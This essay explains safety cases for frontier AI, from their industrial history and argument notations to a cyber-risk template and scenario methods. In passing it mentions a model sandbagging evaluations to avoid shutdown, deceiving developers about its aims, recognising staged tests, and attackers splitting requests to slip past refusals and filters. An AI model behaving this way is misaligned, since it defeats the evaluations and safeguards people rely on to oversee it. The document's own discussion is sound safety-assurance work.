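# Safety cases for advanced AI: explicit arguments and scenario-based reasoning

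## What is a safety case, and in what forms can it be presented?

A safety case is a documented justification, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In the United Kingdom, operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways write safety cases for a regulator, and suppliers of military equipment write them for the Ministry of Defence. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have been working out what a safety case would look like for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

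Many writers on safety cases borrow their definition from the 2007 edition of the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote the definition in full in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for "a given application ...". That last restriction matters a good deal for AI. A developer may have a sound case for a model that people can reach only through a monitored website, but no case for the same model released as a file that anyone can download and modify.

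### The four components

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide the definition of a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. For example, a developer that wants to offer a new chat model to the public might claim that the model gives novices no significant help with cyberattacks.

The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. In their own sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. They expect early AI cases to use something vaguer, or a stand-in such as a limit on what the model can do. The cyber claim is a stand-in because it concerns help to novices rather than the resulting damage. Before anyone can test it, the developer has to decide who counts as a novice (perhaps someone with no security training)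 and how much help is significant, compared with what the same person could get from a search engine. An objective also has to concern outcomes. "We ran the best tests available" is not enough, because it describes a process and a system can still be dangerous after those tests.

Evidence consists of observable facts. To gather it, the developer might run a trial in which novices attempt simulated exercises, half with the model and half with ordinary web search, and ask security professionals to review the transcripts.

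The argument is the developer's explanation of why that evidence is enough. It consists of smaller claims which, if they are all true, imply the objective. A reviewer has to check separately that the smaller claims do imply the objective and that the evidence supports each of them. If the trial finds no difference between the two groups, that result covers only a limited number of people and one set of exercises. To draw a conclusion about novices in general, the developer also has to claim that the participants resembled the people of concern, that they tried hard enough, and that the exercises were close enough to real attacks. Buhl and colleagues place the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument. For the same reason, they would not call a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice a safety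 case.

The scope is the range of conditions under which the argument holds: the version of the model, its safeguards, who has access and for how long. It must also allow for change. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer leaves one margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and from the software people build around the model, and another for additional training. If the model improves beyond these margins, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues concede that scopes for frontier AI will tend to be awkwardly broad, because a widely released general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess one by one. The developer in the example could narrow the scope by limiting the cyber claim to this version of the model, on its own chat service, for twelve months.

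Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as something to write shortly before release. In the older industries, engineers start it at the design stage and keep revising it until the system is retired. Buhl and colleagues recommend much the same for AI, so the two groups differ on this point mainly in emphasis.

### From reactors to language models

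Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace safety cases back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which requires British nuclear sites to have a licence, gave them a legal footing. Wilkinson explains in *Safety Cases* (2002) that one standard licence condition obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

The idea spread to other industries after major accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and the Seveso disaster in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British rules required manufacturers handling dangerous substances to write a safety report. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, endorsed safety cases for the offshore industry and thought they should assure the operators themselves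 first and the regulator second. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, a review of six UK industries, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) report that the defence industry adopted safety cases in 1996. They connect the spread of safety cases with a wider change in regulation, in which regulators increasingly set goals and left operators to demonstrate that they had met them, instead of prescribing technical solutions.

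Wilkinson, a regulator, thought that most of the benefit came from preparing the case. He describes an offshore operator who, while writing a safety case, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this. However, Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort.

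Safety cases existed before the structured argument in the Ministry of Defence's definition. Habli and colleagues date the conceptual basis of that argument to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic. The same research produced the two standard notations for laying out a safety argument as a diagram, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The British rules of 1984 had instead required an account of the substances on the site, the installation, its management, the potential for major accidents and the measures against them. Such a report is probably closer to a set of assessed accident scenarios than to an argument with numbered claims.

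The literature on safety cases for frontier AI begins in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed a framework for justifying the claim that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on safety cases the same year. It noted that two developers had already mentioned them in their plans for more capable models, Anthropic as "affirmative cases" and Google DeepMind as a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team tries to break the safety measures). AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists five papers from December 2024 to June 2025. The earliest is a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities.

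Clymer and colleagues also sorted the available safety arguments into four types, which much of the later work has adopted:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system cannot cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

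The cyber claim about novices is an inability argument, but a modest one, because it doesn't cover what the model could do in the hands of an expert. If the developer conceded that the model could help but pointed to a filter that blocks the relevant answers, that would be a control argument. Relying on the model's trained habit of refusing would be a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down the list as systems grew more capable, because inability arguments fail once a system has the ability. AISI called its template a proof of concept and said that a complete case for a current system would also include arguments about the organisation, for example that relevant staff have the right training.

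### Three questions about form

All four types concern what an argument is based on, and a developer could present any of them in very different ways. The Ministry of Defence's definition requires a structured argument, but people also use the term more loosely. Wilkinson, for example, applies it to statutory safety reports as well. Separating three questions makes much of the disagreement about form easier to follow.

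One way safety cases differ is in whether the author writes out the reasoning. In an explicit argument, the author states the claims, the evidence and the inferences between them, so a reviewer can accept one and reject another. An author can also give a conclusion and some facts, and leave readers to work out the connection.

A safety case can be presented as a diagram or as prose, and the format doesn't determine whether it spells out its reasoning. A careful writer can turn a GSN diagram into numbered paragraphs without losing anything, and a diagram can still leave out steps in the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise AISI's cyber template for this. They point out that in its diagram, a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it.

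Safety cases also differ in their basic unit. In an argument, the unit is a claim, which is either true or false, such as "the participants in the trial resembled real novices". The alternative is a scenario, a described sequence of events that leads from a starting situation to a harm, or to the point where something prevents the harm. In one such scenario, a person with no training decides to attack a company, asks the model for help, gets advice that goes beyond what a search engine would offer, and succeeds. The developer's claim amounts to a denial that this will happen often enough to matter. Scenarios can be written as prose, but engineers also draw them as event trees, with a branch wherever a safeguard might hold or fail. An author can give a reason for every step of a scenario, or for none.

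Whatever the unit, a safety case can have background assumptions and defeaters. A background assumption is something the author takes as true without supporting it in the case, although the conclusion depends on it. In the cyber example, the developer might assume that paid volunteers try as hard as someone with a real motive. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. In the same example, a defeater could be the discovery that half of the volunteers gave up after ten minutes.

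### A scale of forms

The forms in use fall roughly on a scale of how much of the reasoning a reviewer can check piece by piece without asking the author. The table gives invented extracts from five versions of the same case.

| Form | The cyber claim in that form |
|---|---|
| Diagrammed argument | A box at the top holds the claim "Novices get no significant help". Lines lead down to boxes for the smaller claims, and from each of those to a test result. |
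| Argument in prose | "Novices with the model did no better than novices with web search. For the reasons below, the participants and exercises were representative, so the result holds for novices in general." |
| List of assessed risk pathways | "Pathway 1: a novice relies on the model to plan an attack. Likelihood: very low. Pathway 2: a novice relies on it to rescue a failed attempt. Likelihood: low; damage: limited." |
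| Single narrative | "An untrained user asks for help with an attack. The model offers general advice of the kind found in textbooks, the user cannot apply it, and the attempt goes nowhere." |
| Overall expert judgement | "Our security specialists worked with the model for six weeks. In their view it gives novices no significant help." |

A risk pathway is a scenario that the author of a safety report names and assesses as one route to harm.

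Going from a diagram to prose changes only the layout, while going from a prose argument to a list of pathways changes the unit from claims to events. A thorough pathway report may well contain more written reasoning than a hasty argument does. In the last row, the document doesn't include the reasoning. The specialists may be right, but a reviewer who doubts their conclusion can examine only their credentials and the six weeks they spent. The scale does not rank quality, because a bad argument can still be drawn as a neat diagram.

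Most real safety cases mix explicit argument with other forms, such as scenarios and expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues split the claim that a system will not cause a catastrophe into separate threat models, their term for the ways a catastrophe might come about, and then argue against each. Similarly, in their worked GSN example, Feakins and colleagues place two hazardous events under the top goal, a model that deceives its developers about its aims and a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Beneath each, they argue from the controls in place during development, during deployment and afterwards. Descriptions of what might go wrong therefore determine the main branches of what looks like a pure argument. Expert judgement tends to enter at lower levels of the argument. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the evidence includes a consultation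 with experts to decide which capabilities a safe model must not have.

In its 2024 plans, AISI left open the question of how much structure is ideal. It noted that both GSN and CAE can accommodate a case with a formal structure at the top and looser material underneath, and in any event it expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. A developer actually making the cyber claim would probably produce such a mixed document, with a short argument at the front, a list of ways a novice might misuse the model, the trial results, and expert opinion at several points.

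## How is a safety case built as an explicit argument?

The short argument at the front of such a document must connect test results to a claim about safety. The usual ways of writing down that connection go back to Toulmin, who in the 1950s studied how people argue in courtrooms and other practical settings, where strict proof is rarely available.

### Toulmin's scheme

Toulmin divided an argument into parts according to what each part contributes. The cyber claim about novices illustrates the five that matter most for safety cases:

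- Claim: the model gives novices no significant help with cyberattacks.
- Data: in a trial, novices with the model did no better than novices with web search.
- Warrant: people who get no benefit from the model in realistic exercises would get none in a real attack.
- Backing: in earlier studies, scores on such exercises predicted how well people did in real security work.
- Rebuttal: the step fails if the participants had little reason to try.

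A reviewer who asks "how do you know?" wants data, and one who accepts the data but asks "so what?" wants the warrant. People rarely state their warrants in conversation because the listener usually shares them, but readers of an AI safety case often don't. Two experts can agree on every score in the trial and still disagree about whether exercises of this kind predict anything. If nobody wrote the warrant down, they may argue for a long time before noticing that they disagree about it.

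### CAE and GSN

In a Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) diagram, the evidence is at the bottom and the claims are above it. An argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it, and is roughly equivalent to Toulmin's warrant. If an argument holds only under some further condition, the author states that condition in a side claim, which needs its own support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say they often omit side claims from the outlines in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for brevity, though a real case would have to state and justify them.

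A Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram has six kinds of element. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines a goal as a claim that needs justifying, a strategy as an explanation of how the author gets from a goal to smaller goals, and a solution as evidence that directly supports a goal. The other three (context, assumptions and justifications) clarify how to understand the box beside them. Arrows mean either "supported by" or "in the context of". In the cyber example, the goal "novices get no significant help" could have a context box that defines a novice, a strategy ("argue over each way a novice might misuse the model"), a smaller goal for each way, and a solution at the bottom that refers to the trial report.

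Engineers originally wrote their safety arguments as free text. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) says they turned to diagrams because not every engineer writes clearly and the people involved could not be sure they all understood the text the same way. The same paper rates GSN as the more fine-grained of the two notations, with extra features for modules and reusable patterns. GSN is also well established. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

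### Five kinds of step

An argument in CAE normally takes one of five forms, called blocks, which researchers identified by studying real safety cases. Each form holds under different conditions.

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. "The model gives no significant help with attacks" becomes one claim about phishing, one about malware, and so on. The parts have to cover the whole, and the whole has to be safe if every part is. That second condition can fail, because ten risks may each be acceptable when their sum is not.
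- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for example a test suite in place of real attacks. The two have to be alike in the respects that matter.
- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "No significant help" might become "at most five per cent more exercises solved". The precise version has to capture what people were worried about.
- Calculation or proof derives a value from other values, such as a total delay from the delays at each stage. The formula and the inputs have to be right.
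- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a document or a result. The evidence has to be sound and has to bear on that very claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) deliberately keep the set of building blocks small in *Assurance 2.0*. They expect this to make building a case less confusing, because each block has known conditions that the author must meet.

### The cyber template from top to bottom

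*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written jointly by researchers at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies these steps to cyber risk. The developer makes an inability argument, which claims that the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues state the risk limit in words because they think connecting test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet deliver.

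The developer first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Because people understand conventional attacks fairly well, the developer can list risk models for them, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. In their main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert" such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The next rank up is a "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience. The developer claims that the model cannot raise the analyst to the apprentice's level.

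The developer tests that claim with proxy tasks, since analysts can't be allowed to attack a real power grid. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. Before setting the pass mark, the evaluators need to know how analysts and apprentices score with only internet search.

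The developer then measures performance on the exercises, which people may attempt with the model's help and the model may attempt alone or with some guidance from an evaluator. Tests of the model alone matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build it into an agent more capable than a person typing questions into a chat window.

| Stage | What the developer claims | What the step needs |
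|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | The two kinds cover every relevant attack |
| Risk models | The model cannot raise the analyst to apprentice level, and the same goes for the other listed cases | The list includes the easiest routes to unacceptable harm |
| Proxy tasks | Performance stays below the apprentice mark on both sets of exercises | The exercises and marks reflect real attacks |
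| Set-ups | Performance stays below the mark in every set-up | The set-ups cover the ways an attacker would use the model |
| Results | The recorded scores are below the mark | The evaluators made no serious errors and drew out the model's full ability |

The last row gets the most attention. A model may score badly because the evaluators prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools. It may also underperform on purpose (called sandbagging), for example to avoid being shut down. To address both possibilities, the developer can offer evidence that scores stayed low after it trained the model further on examples of successful attacks. Goemans and colleagues concede that this evidence is limited because a state might have better training examples than the evaluators.

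Further up the argument, the developer takes a shortcut in choosing risk models by testing at least the easiest routes to harm, assuming that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is plausible but far from certain, because an analyst may fail with advice that an expert could have used. Goemans and colleagues also concede that their measure of help leaves out the volume of attacks. If the model lets an apprentice run a hundred attacks at once, each no more skilful than before, the damage may be much greater even though nobody has moved up a rank.

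Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside validation as a remedy.

They wrote this for the models of 2024, which they thought very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and they noted that no earlier release had led to novel cyberattacks. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, still thought an inability argument might be adequate for the models of early 2025. A developer cannot carry these judgements over to a frontier model of 2026 and would have to run the evaluations again. If the new model lets an analyst work like a junior security professional, the inability argument fails, however careful the rest of the case is.

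### A claim without an argument

Feakins and colleagues criticise the claim about novel attacks because it rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. The template supports this criticism. Goemans and colleagues name an argument wherever they break a claim into smaller ones. But under the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, they list only evidence that the developer monitors for new threats, has a policy for revising the safety case, and has an emergency protocol for taking the system offline.

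This is weak evidence about the notation. Goemans and colleagues treat other claims the same way. For example, their claim to have picked the right risk models rests directly on validation by outsiders. GSN lets an author link a goal directly to its evidence, as Feakins and colleagues do in their own GSN example.

The more serious problem is that the evidence doesn't fit the claim. Monitoring and an emergency protocol can limit the damage from a new kind of attack once somebody has noticed it, but they cannot show that the system poses no risk of one. A developer who was sure of that would have little need for them. In effect, this branch is a control argument inside a template for inability arguments. Goemans and colleagues explain in their prose that nobody can list unknown attacks in advance, so the developer should watch for them after release. They also acknowledge two reasons for doubt,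 which are that the harm could come faster than anyone can respond and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. But they do not state, in a form that a reviewer could accept or reject, why watching is enough.

Barrett and colleagues had supplied one a year before the York paper. In their reconstruction, which they call hypothetical, one claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel attack and take the model offline. Three smaller claims support it, covering monitoring, revising the safety case and the emergency protocol. If these allow four days, two days and one day, for example, the total is seven only when no time passes between stages, and Barrett and colleagues state that condition as a side claim. In a second branch, about limiting the damage, they infer that an attack made possible by AI will not cause losses of more than $1 billion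 within seven days of its detection, because no past novel attack has done so.

Writing out the steps makes their weaknesses easy to see. Staff may not follow the emergency protocol under pressure, a possibility that Barrett and colleagues list as a defeater. The inference about damage looks weaker still, because it uses the record of past attacks to put a limit on the damage from attacks that are by definition unlike past ones. Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their version is strong, and they add that it counts only financial losses. So the York objection holds for the original template, but when Barrett and colleagues filled in the missing argument, they made it easier to see how little supports the claim.

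### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an argument is deductive if true premises guarantee its conclusion, and inductive if they only make it likely. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that people who write safety cases often settle for inductive steps, and they recommend ultimately making every step from claim to claim deductive.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. Suppose the rule for deciding whether a test result is correct (the "oracle") is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the software they actually intend to use. The whole testing process is then sound only if nothing else can go wrong with testing. To make the step deductive, the safety case's author adds that condition as a side claim, which then needs its own evidence. Early in a project, when such evidence doesn't yet exist, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a software tool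 could insert a side claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it as a reminder.

The logic involved is simple. Barrett and colleagues, who follow Bloomfield and Rushby, use two rules. Write A, B and C for the three smaller claims about monitoring, revision and withdrawal, and T for the claim that the whole process takes at most seven days. The first rule, conjunction introduction, allows the author to join three true statements into one:

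A, B, C, therefore A ∧ B ∧ C

The side claim, put in logical form, is (A ∧ B ∧ C) → T: if all three hold, then T holds. The second rule, modus ponens, combines the two:

A ∧ B ∧ C, and (A ∧ B ∧ C) → T, therefore T

An author can make any bad inference valid by adding the premise "if these things are true, then so is the conclusion", but this only moves the doubt from the step into the side claim. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the move as the benefit, because a reviewer can challenge a specific sentence instead of wondering whether something is wrong somewhere in the step. The benefit depends on the side claim having some content. A reviewer can investigate the claim "the three activities follow one another without delay", but "the three claims are sufficient" leaves them nothing to investigate.

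The step from evidence to a claim is not deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a test result can only make a claim plausible, and they propose that once the evidence is weighty enough, the author may treat the claim as true for the rest of the argument. To judge the weight, they ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. They mostly prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers for this. Suppose that engineers checked their oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system, and that the requirements have changed since. The old check would look just as good whether or not the oracle handles the new requirements, so it provides no evidence about them. The same reasoning applies to the cyber template. A low score is likely if the model lacks the skill, but it's also likely if the evaluators prompted the model badly,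 so the score is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill until the developer has ruled out bad prompting.

### What a reviewer can check

People who favour explicit arguments often say that a reviewer can check them. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) sets out the standard view, in which confidence in a conclusion depends on whether the inference is valid and on confidence in each premise. Checking an argument can therefore mean checking that the conclusion follows from the premises, or that each premise has evidence. A reviewer will also want to know that the argument leaves out nothing the conclusion needs.

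A program can check whether a conclusion follows once someone has translated the argument into a formal language. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) discuss using a machine-checked logic so that a computer can verify that the argument is consistent and well founded. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies a logic-programming engine to cases in the style of Bloomfield and Rushby. Other checks need no logic. *Resolute* (2014) notes that GSN forbids circular chains of reasoning, and a program can find these loops from the arrows alone. However, it will miss a loop if the writer assumes the conclusion in different words. Barrett and colleagues warn about this and about key terms that change meaning partway through an argument.

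In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for the claim that conventional and novel attacks cover all relevant attacks, because they treat the two as opposites and the claim as true by logic. If someone encoded "novel" as "not conventional", an automated check would confirm the claim. However, their glossary defines a conventional attack as one whose techniques are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition, because it is known but not currently observed. A careful person can find this gap by reading the definitions, but a program could find it only if someone had encoded the definitions as well as the labels, and that person would probably have noticed the gap first.

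A program can confirm that every claim at the bottom of the diagram links to a file of evidence. A person who knows the subject has to judge whether the file supports the claim, as with the oracle that engineers had checked against the wrong version.

Completeness is the hardest to check. A program can compare a case with a list of hazards and report any that the author missed, but neither a program nor a person can check the list for hazards that nobody has thought of. Apart from the two kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues make two completeness claims without evidence. They assume that they have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks, and that poor technique and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might understate a model's ability. They describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. In an explicit argument,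 the author at least states the claim of completeness, so a reviewer can ask for the reasons behind it.

### Is formal logic worth the trouble?

In 2015 Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, asked whether formal versions of safety arguments were a solution in search of a problem. He granted that engineers can sometimes prove that a program matches its specification, but it doesn't follow that formal logic will improve a safety argument, or improve it enough to justify the cost. It might even do harm by excluding people who can't read formal logic, often including the doctors, pilots or security specialists most likely to spot a false premise. Graydon surveyed the literature to see whether anyone had demonstrated the benefits, and *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that he covered twenty studies.

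Defenders of formal methods have a fair reply to the first point. Nemouchi and colleagues note that safety cases can suffer from logical fallacies and missing evidence, and a machine check would catch some of these. They largely agree with Graydon on the second point, since they accept that people are the main readers of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby take a middle course, holding an argument in ordinary language to the standard of a deductive proof without requiring symbols, so a specialist can still read every line. A 2019 survey, *Assurance of System Safety*, found it unclear whether, and by how much, formality increases confidence in an argument.

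Graydon probably has the better argument for cases like the cyber template. The steps are so simple that a formal check would find few mistakes in them. The serious doubts are about whether capture-the-flag exercises resemble real attacks and whether the list of risk models is long enough, and translating those premises into logic doesn't make them less doubtful. Machine checks should be more useful for very large cases, where a reviewer can easily lose track of which claims still lack support.

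### From one model to a whole system

The cyber template covers one kind of risk from one model. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use GSN to show how such an argument could fit into a larger safety case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top-level argument is ethical and addresses who benefits from a system, who bears its risks and whether that is fair. It is supported by an argument about the safety of the whole system, including the people and organisations around the AI. Arguments about individual models come below that, with one pattern for models that have a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models.

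A medical example shows the intended benefit of an explicit argument. An AI system recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes of dose are dangerous. In tests on past cases, the system recommended a large change for 35% of patients, while doctors had made one for 3%. The developers changed the information the model received and added a penalty for large changes to its training, and the system's figure fell to 8%. A reader can trace the reasoning from the danger to the patient, through the requirement on the model and the change in training, to the test result, and can ask why 8% is good enough when the figure for doctors was 3%.

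For general-purpose models the chain is harder to build, because nobody knows in advance what people will use the model for. The York pattern starts from the goal that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes" and addresses one capability at a time. For each, the developer uses one or more of the four types of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguished. The developer must also define terms such as "unacceptable outcome" in context boxes. The York paper objects to treating a capability as a harm in itself, because harm also requires a person with bad intentions and the means to act on them. That objection is stronger against a test score alone than against the cyber template, because every risk model in the template specifies an attacker and a target.

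### Language models as authors and reviewers

People can easily fill in templates mechanically. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a range of templates, from something like a legal form for a will, where someone else has done the thinking and the user supplies the details, to a template that handles routine matters and leaves the hard thinking to the user. They regarded their own templates for autonomous systems as scaffolding, closer to the second kind. Feakins and colleagues similarly warn against turning safety arguments into fixed standards. A form to fill in would be premature for frontier AI because researchers still disagree about what the right claims are.

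Researchers have nevertheless made some progress on automatic drafting. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* describes a method in which researchers express a pattern as formal rules and have GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o generate a case that follows it. An earlier study, *Trusta* (2023), tested language models on 57 fragments of safety cases from seven fields and reported average similarities in meaning of mostly 50 to 80 per cent. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current ones could do. Similarity is also a limited measure, because a draft can closely resemble a good argument and still lack a side claim on which the whole argument depends.

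Later work has turned to reviewing safety cases, which is slow for humans because a case can run to several hundred pages. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes precise review rules for GSN cases, which the researchers turned into prompts for a language model to apply. Others use language models to raise doubts about a case, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) concerns how to grade those doubts automatically. A language model can in principle go further than a logic engine, because it can read definitions and might well detect an attack that is neither conventional nor novel. But if it reports that the proxy tasks are realistic, a human reviewer has to ask for evidence, and the developer still needs data on how people who do well in the exercises perform against real systems.

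## How can scenarios support or defeat a claim of safety?

The cyber template depends on its list of risk models, each of which outlines a scenario. If the list omits an easy route to harm, the developer can be wrong about the AI model's safety even if everything else in the case is correct. How much a scenario contributes to a safety case depends on the kind of scenario and on whether it is used to attack or defend the claim of safety.

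### Four kinds of scenario

Safety engineers write hazard scenarios, which describe how an accident could happen, to find a step that they can remove or guard. Feakins and colleagues, following an international standard, define a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In a chemical plant, the hazard might be a tank of flammable liquid and the hazardous event a leak. The scenario is the whole sequence in which a valve sticks, the tank overflows and the vapour reaches a spark.

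AI researchers more often use the term "threat model", which Feakins and colleagues consider roughly equivalent to "hazardous event". A threat model usually includes an opponent, such as a criminal or a model with aims of its own. Risk pathways in safety reports are also threat models, and Anthropic has organised one report around nine of them. Unlike a faulty valve, an opponent can look for a way around a fix. For example, an attacker whose request is blocked by a filter will try different wording.

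A long narrative of the future covers months or years, often with dates and invented companies. Wherever events could go several ways, the author picks one.

Researchers act out the scenario in a staged test. They might tell a model that it works for a small firm, leave the password to a competitor's (fake) server where the model will find it, and record what it does. This produces an observation, whereas a threat model or a narrative is only a description that somebody has to judge. If the model breaks in, the researchers know it will do so in at least one situation. They learn less if it doesn't, because it may have recognised the test.

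### One scenario against the claim

A single scenario can defeat the claim that harm is very unlikely. If a scenario S ends in a harm H, then H is at least as probable as S:

P(H) ≥ P(S)

A critic can refute the claim by showing that scenario S alone is more probable than the developer's limit, without discussing the rest of the safety case. The stricter the limit, the less probable such a scenario needs to be. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of one in ten million a year, so a single route to 1,000 deaths with a yearly probability of one in a million would put the system at ten times the limit.

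Nobody can measure such small probabilities for an AI system, so people argue about whether a scenario is credible. A reasonable test is whether researchers have seen people or models do each step, or something close to it, and whether any known safeguard would interrupt the sequence. Being able to imagine the scenario isn't enough. The harm also has to depend on the system, so a novice who guesses a power company's password without the system's help is no evidence against the cyber claim.

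Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but never more probable. "A novice uses the model to attack a hospital" is at least as probable as the same attack on a particular hospital through an unpatched printer. A critic therefore does best with the most general scenario that is still concrete enough to check.

Some safety claims are harder to defeat with a scenario alone. British regulators generally ask operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means operators can stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they gain. Feakins and colleagues turn to this principle because the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would otherwise rule out any system. To defeat a claim based on this principle, a critic usually has to describe a credible scenario and name a practicable measure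 that the developer has not taken.

### Blocked scenarios and the completeness claim

To defend a claim of safety, a developer needs more than one scenario. The usual argument has this form:

1. If the model causes serious harm, it does so through scenario A, B or C.
2. The safeguards prevent A.
3. The safeguards prevent B.
4. The safeguards prevent C.
5. Therefore, the model does not cause serious harm.

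The argument is valid, and premise 1 is its completeness claim. Without it, the other three premises show only that the model causes no harm through A, B or C, and the model could still cause a disaster through D.

The other premises can fail too. Suppose A is "a novice relies on the model to plan an attack". The developer tests requests that openly mention an attack, finds that the model refuses them, and marks A as prevented. But a novice could split the plan into twenty harmless-looking questions. The developer has blocked only one version of A, but premise 2 covers all of them.

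Developers can rarely claim that they have prevented a scenario. Usually they can claim only that each scenario is unlikely, and the small risks add up. The scenarios may also affect one another. An attacker who finds one route blocked may switch to another, so an estimate of the second route's likelihood made while the first was open will probably be too low.

A developer can support the completeness claim in two main ways. One is to divide the possibilities by logic, for example into attackers with technical training and attackers without it. This leaves nobody out, but the categories are so broad that the developer can hardly show that the safeguards block a whole category. The other is to list specific scenarios, which are easier to block but may not cover everything. The developer can complete the list with an entry for "any other route", but must then show that the unlisted routes carry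 little risk. The evidence might be years of use without surprises, which a newly trained model lacks, or a search by outsiders who were free to look anywhere and found nothing new.

### Methods for finding scenarios

Engineers have developed several methods that make the search for scenarios more systematic than asking a group of experts what worries them.

The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team goes through the design of a plant one part at a time and combines each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "reverse" and "flow", the team asks what could make liquid run backwards through a pipe, what would happen next, and what would stop it. A team could study the path from a user's message to the model's answer in the same way. For the filter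 that checks messages, "less" might lead the team to consider whether the filter reads only the last message of a long conversation, and "late" whether it reacts after the user has read the answer.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for a missile system. The analyst starts from the harm and works backwards, listing the causes of each event and joining them with an AND gate if the event needs all of them, or an OR gate if any one is enough. For example, a novice's successful attack might require useful advice AND the skill to apply it. The advice could come from the public service, if the model answers AND the filter misses the answer, OR from a stolen copy of the model that has no safeguards. The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of causes that are sufficient for the harm. One set here is a stolen copy plus the skill to use its advice, which neither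 the model's refusals nor the filter would prevent. If the analyst forgot about theft, the tree would omit this set, and in experiments people have tended to overlook what an incomplete fault tree leaves out.

An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, with a branch at each safeguard. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 novices a year ask the model for help with an attack. The model refuses 90% of them, the filter stops 80% of the answers the model gives, and 5% of the novices who receive advice succeed.

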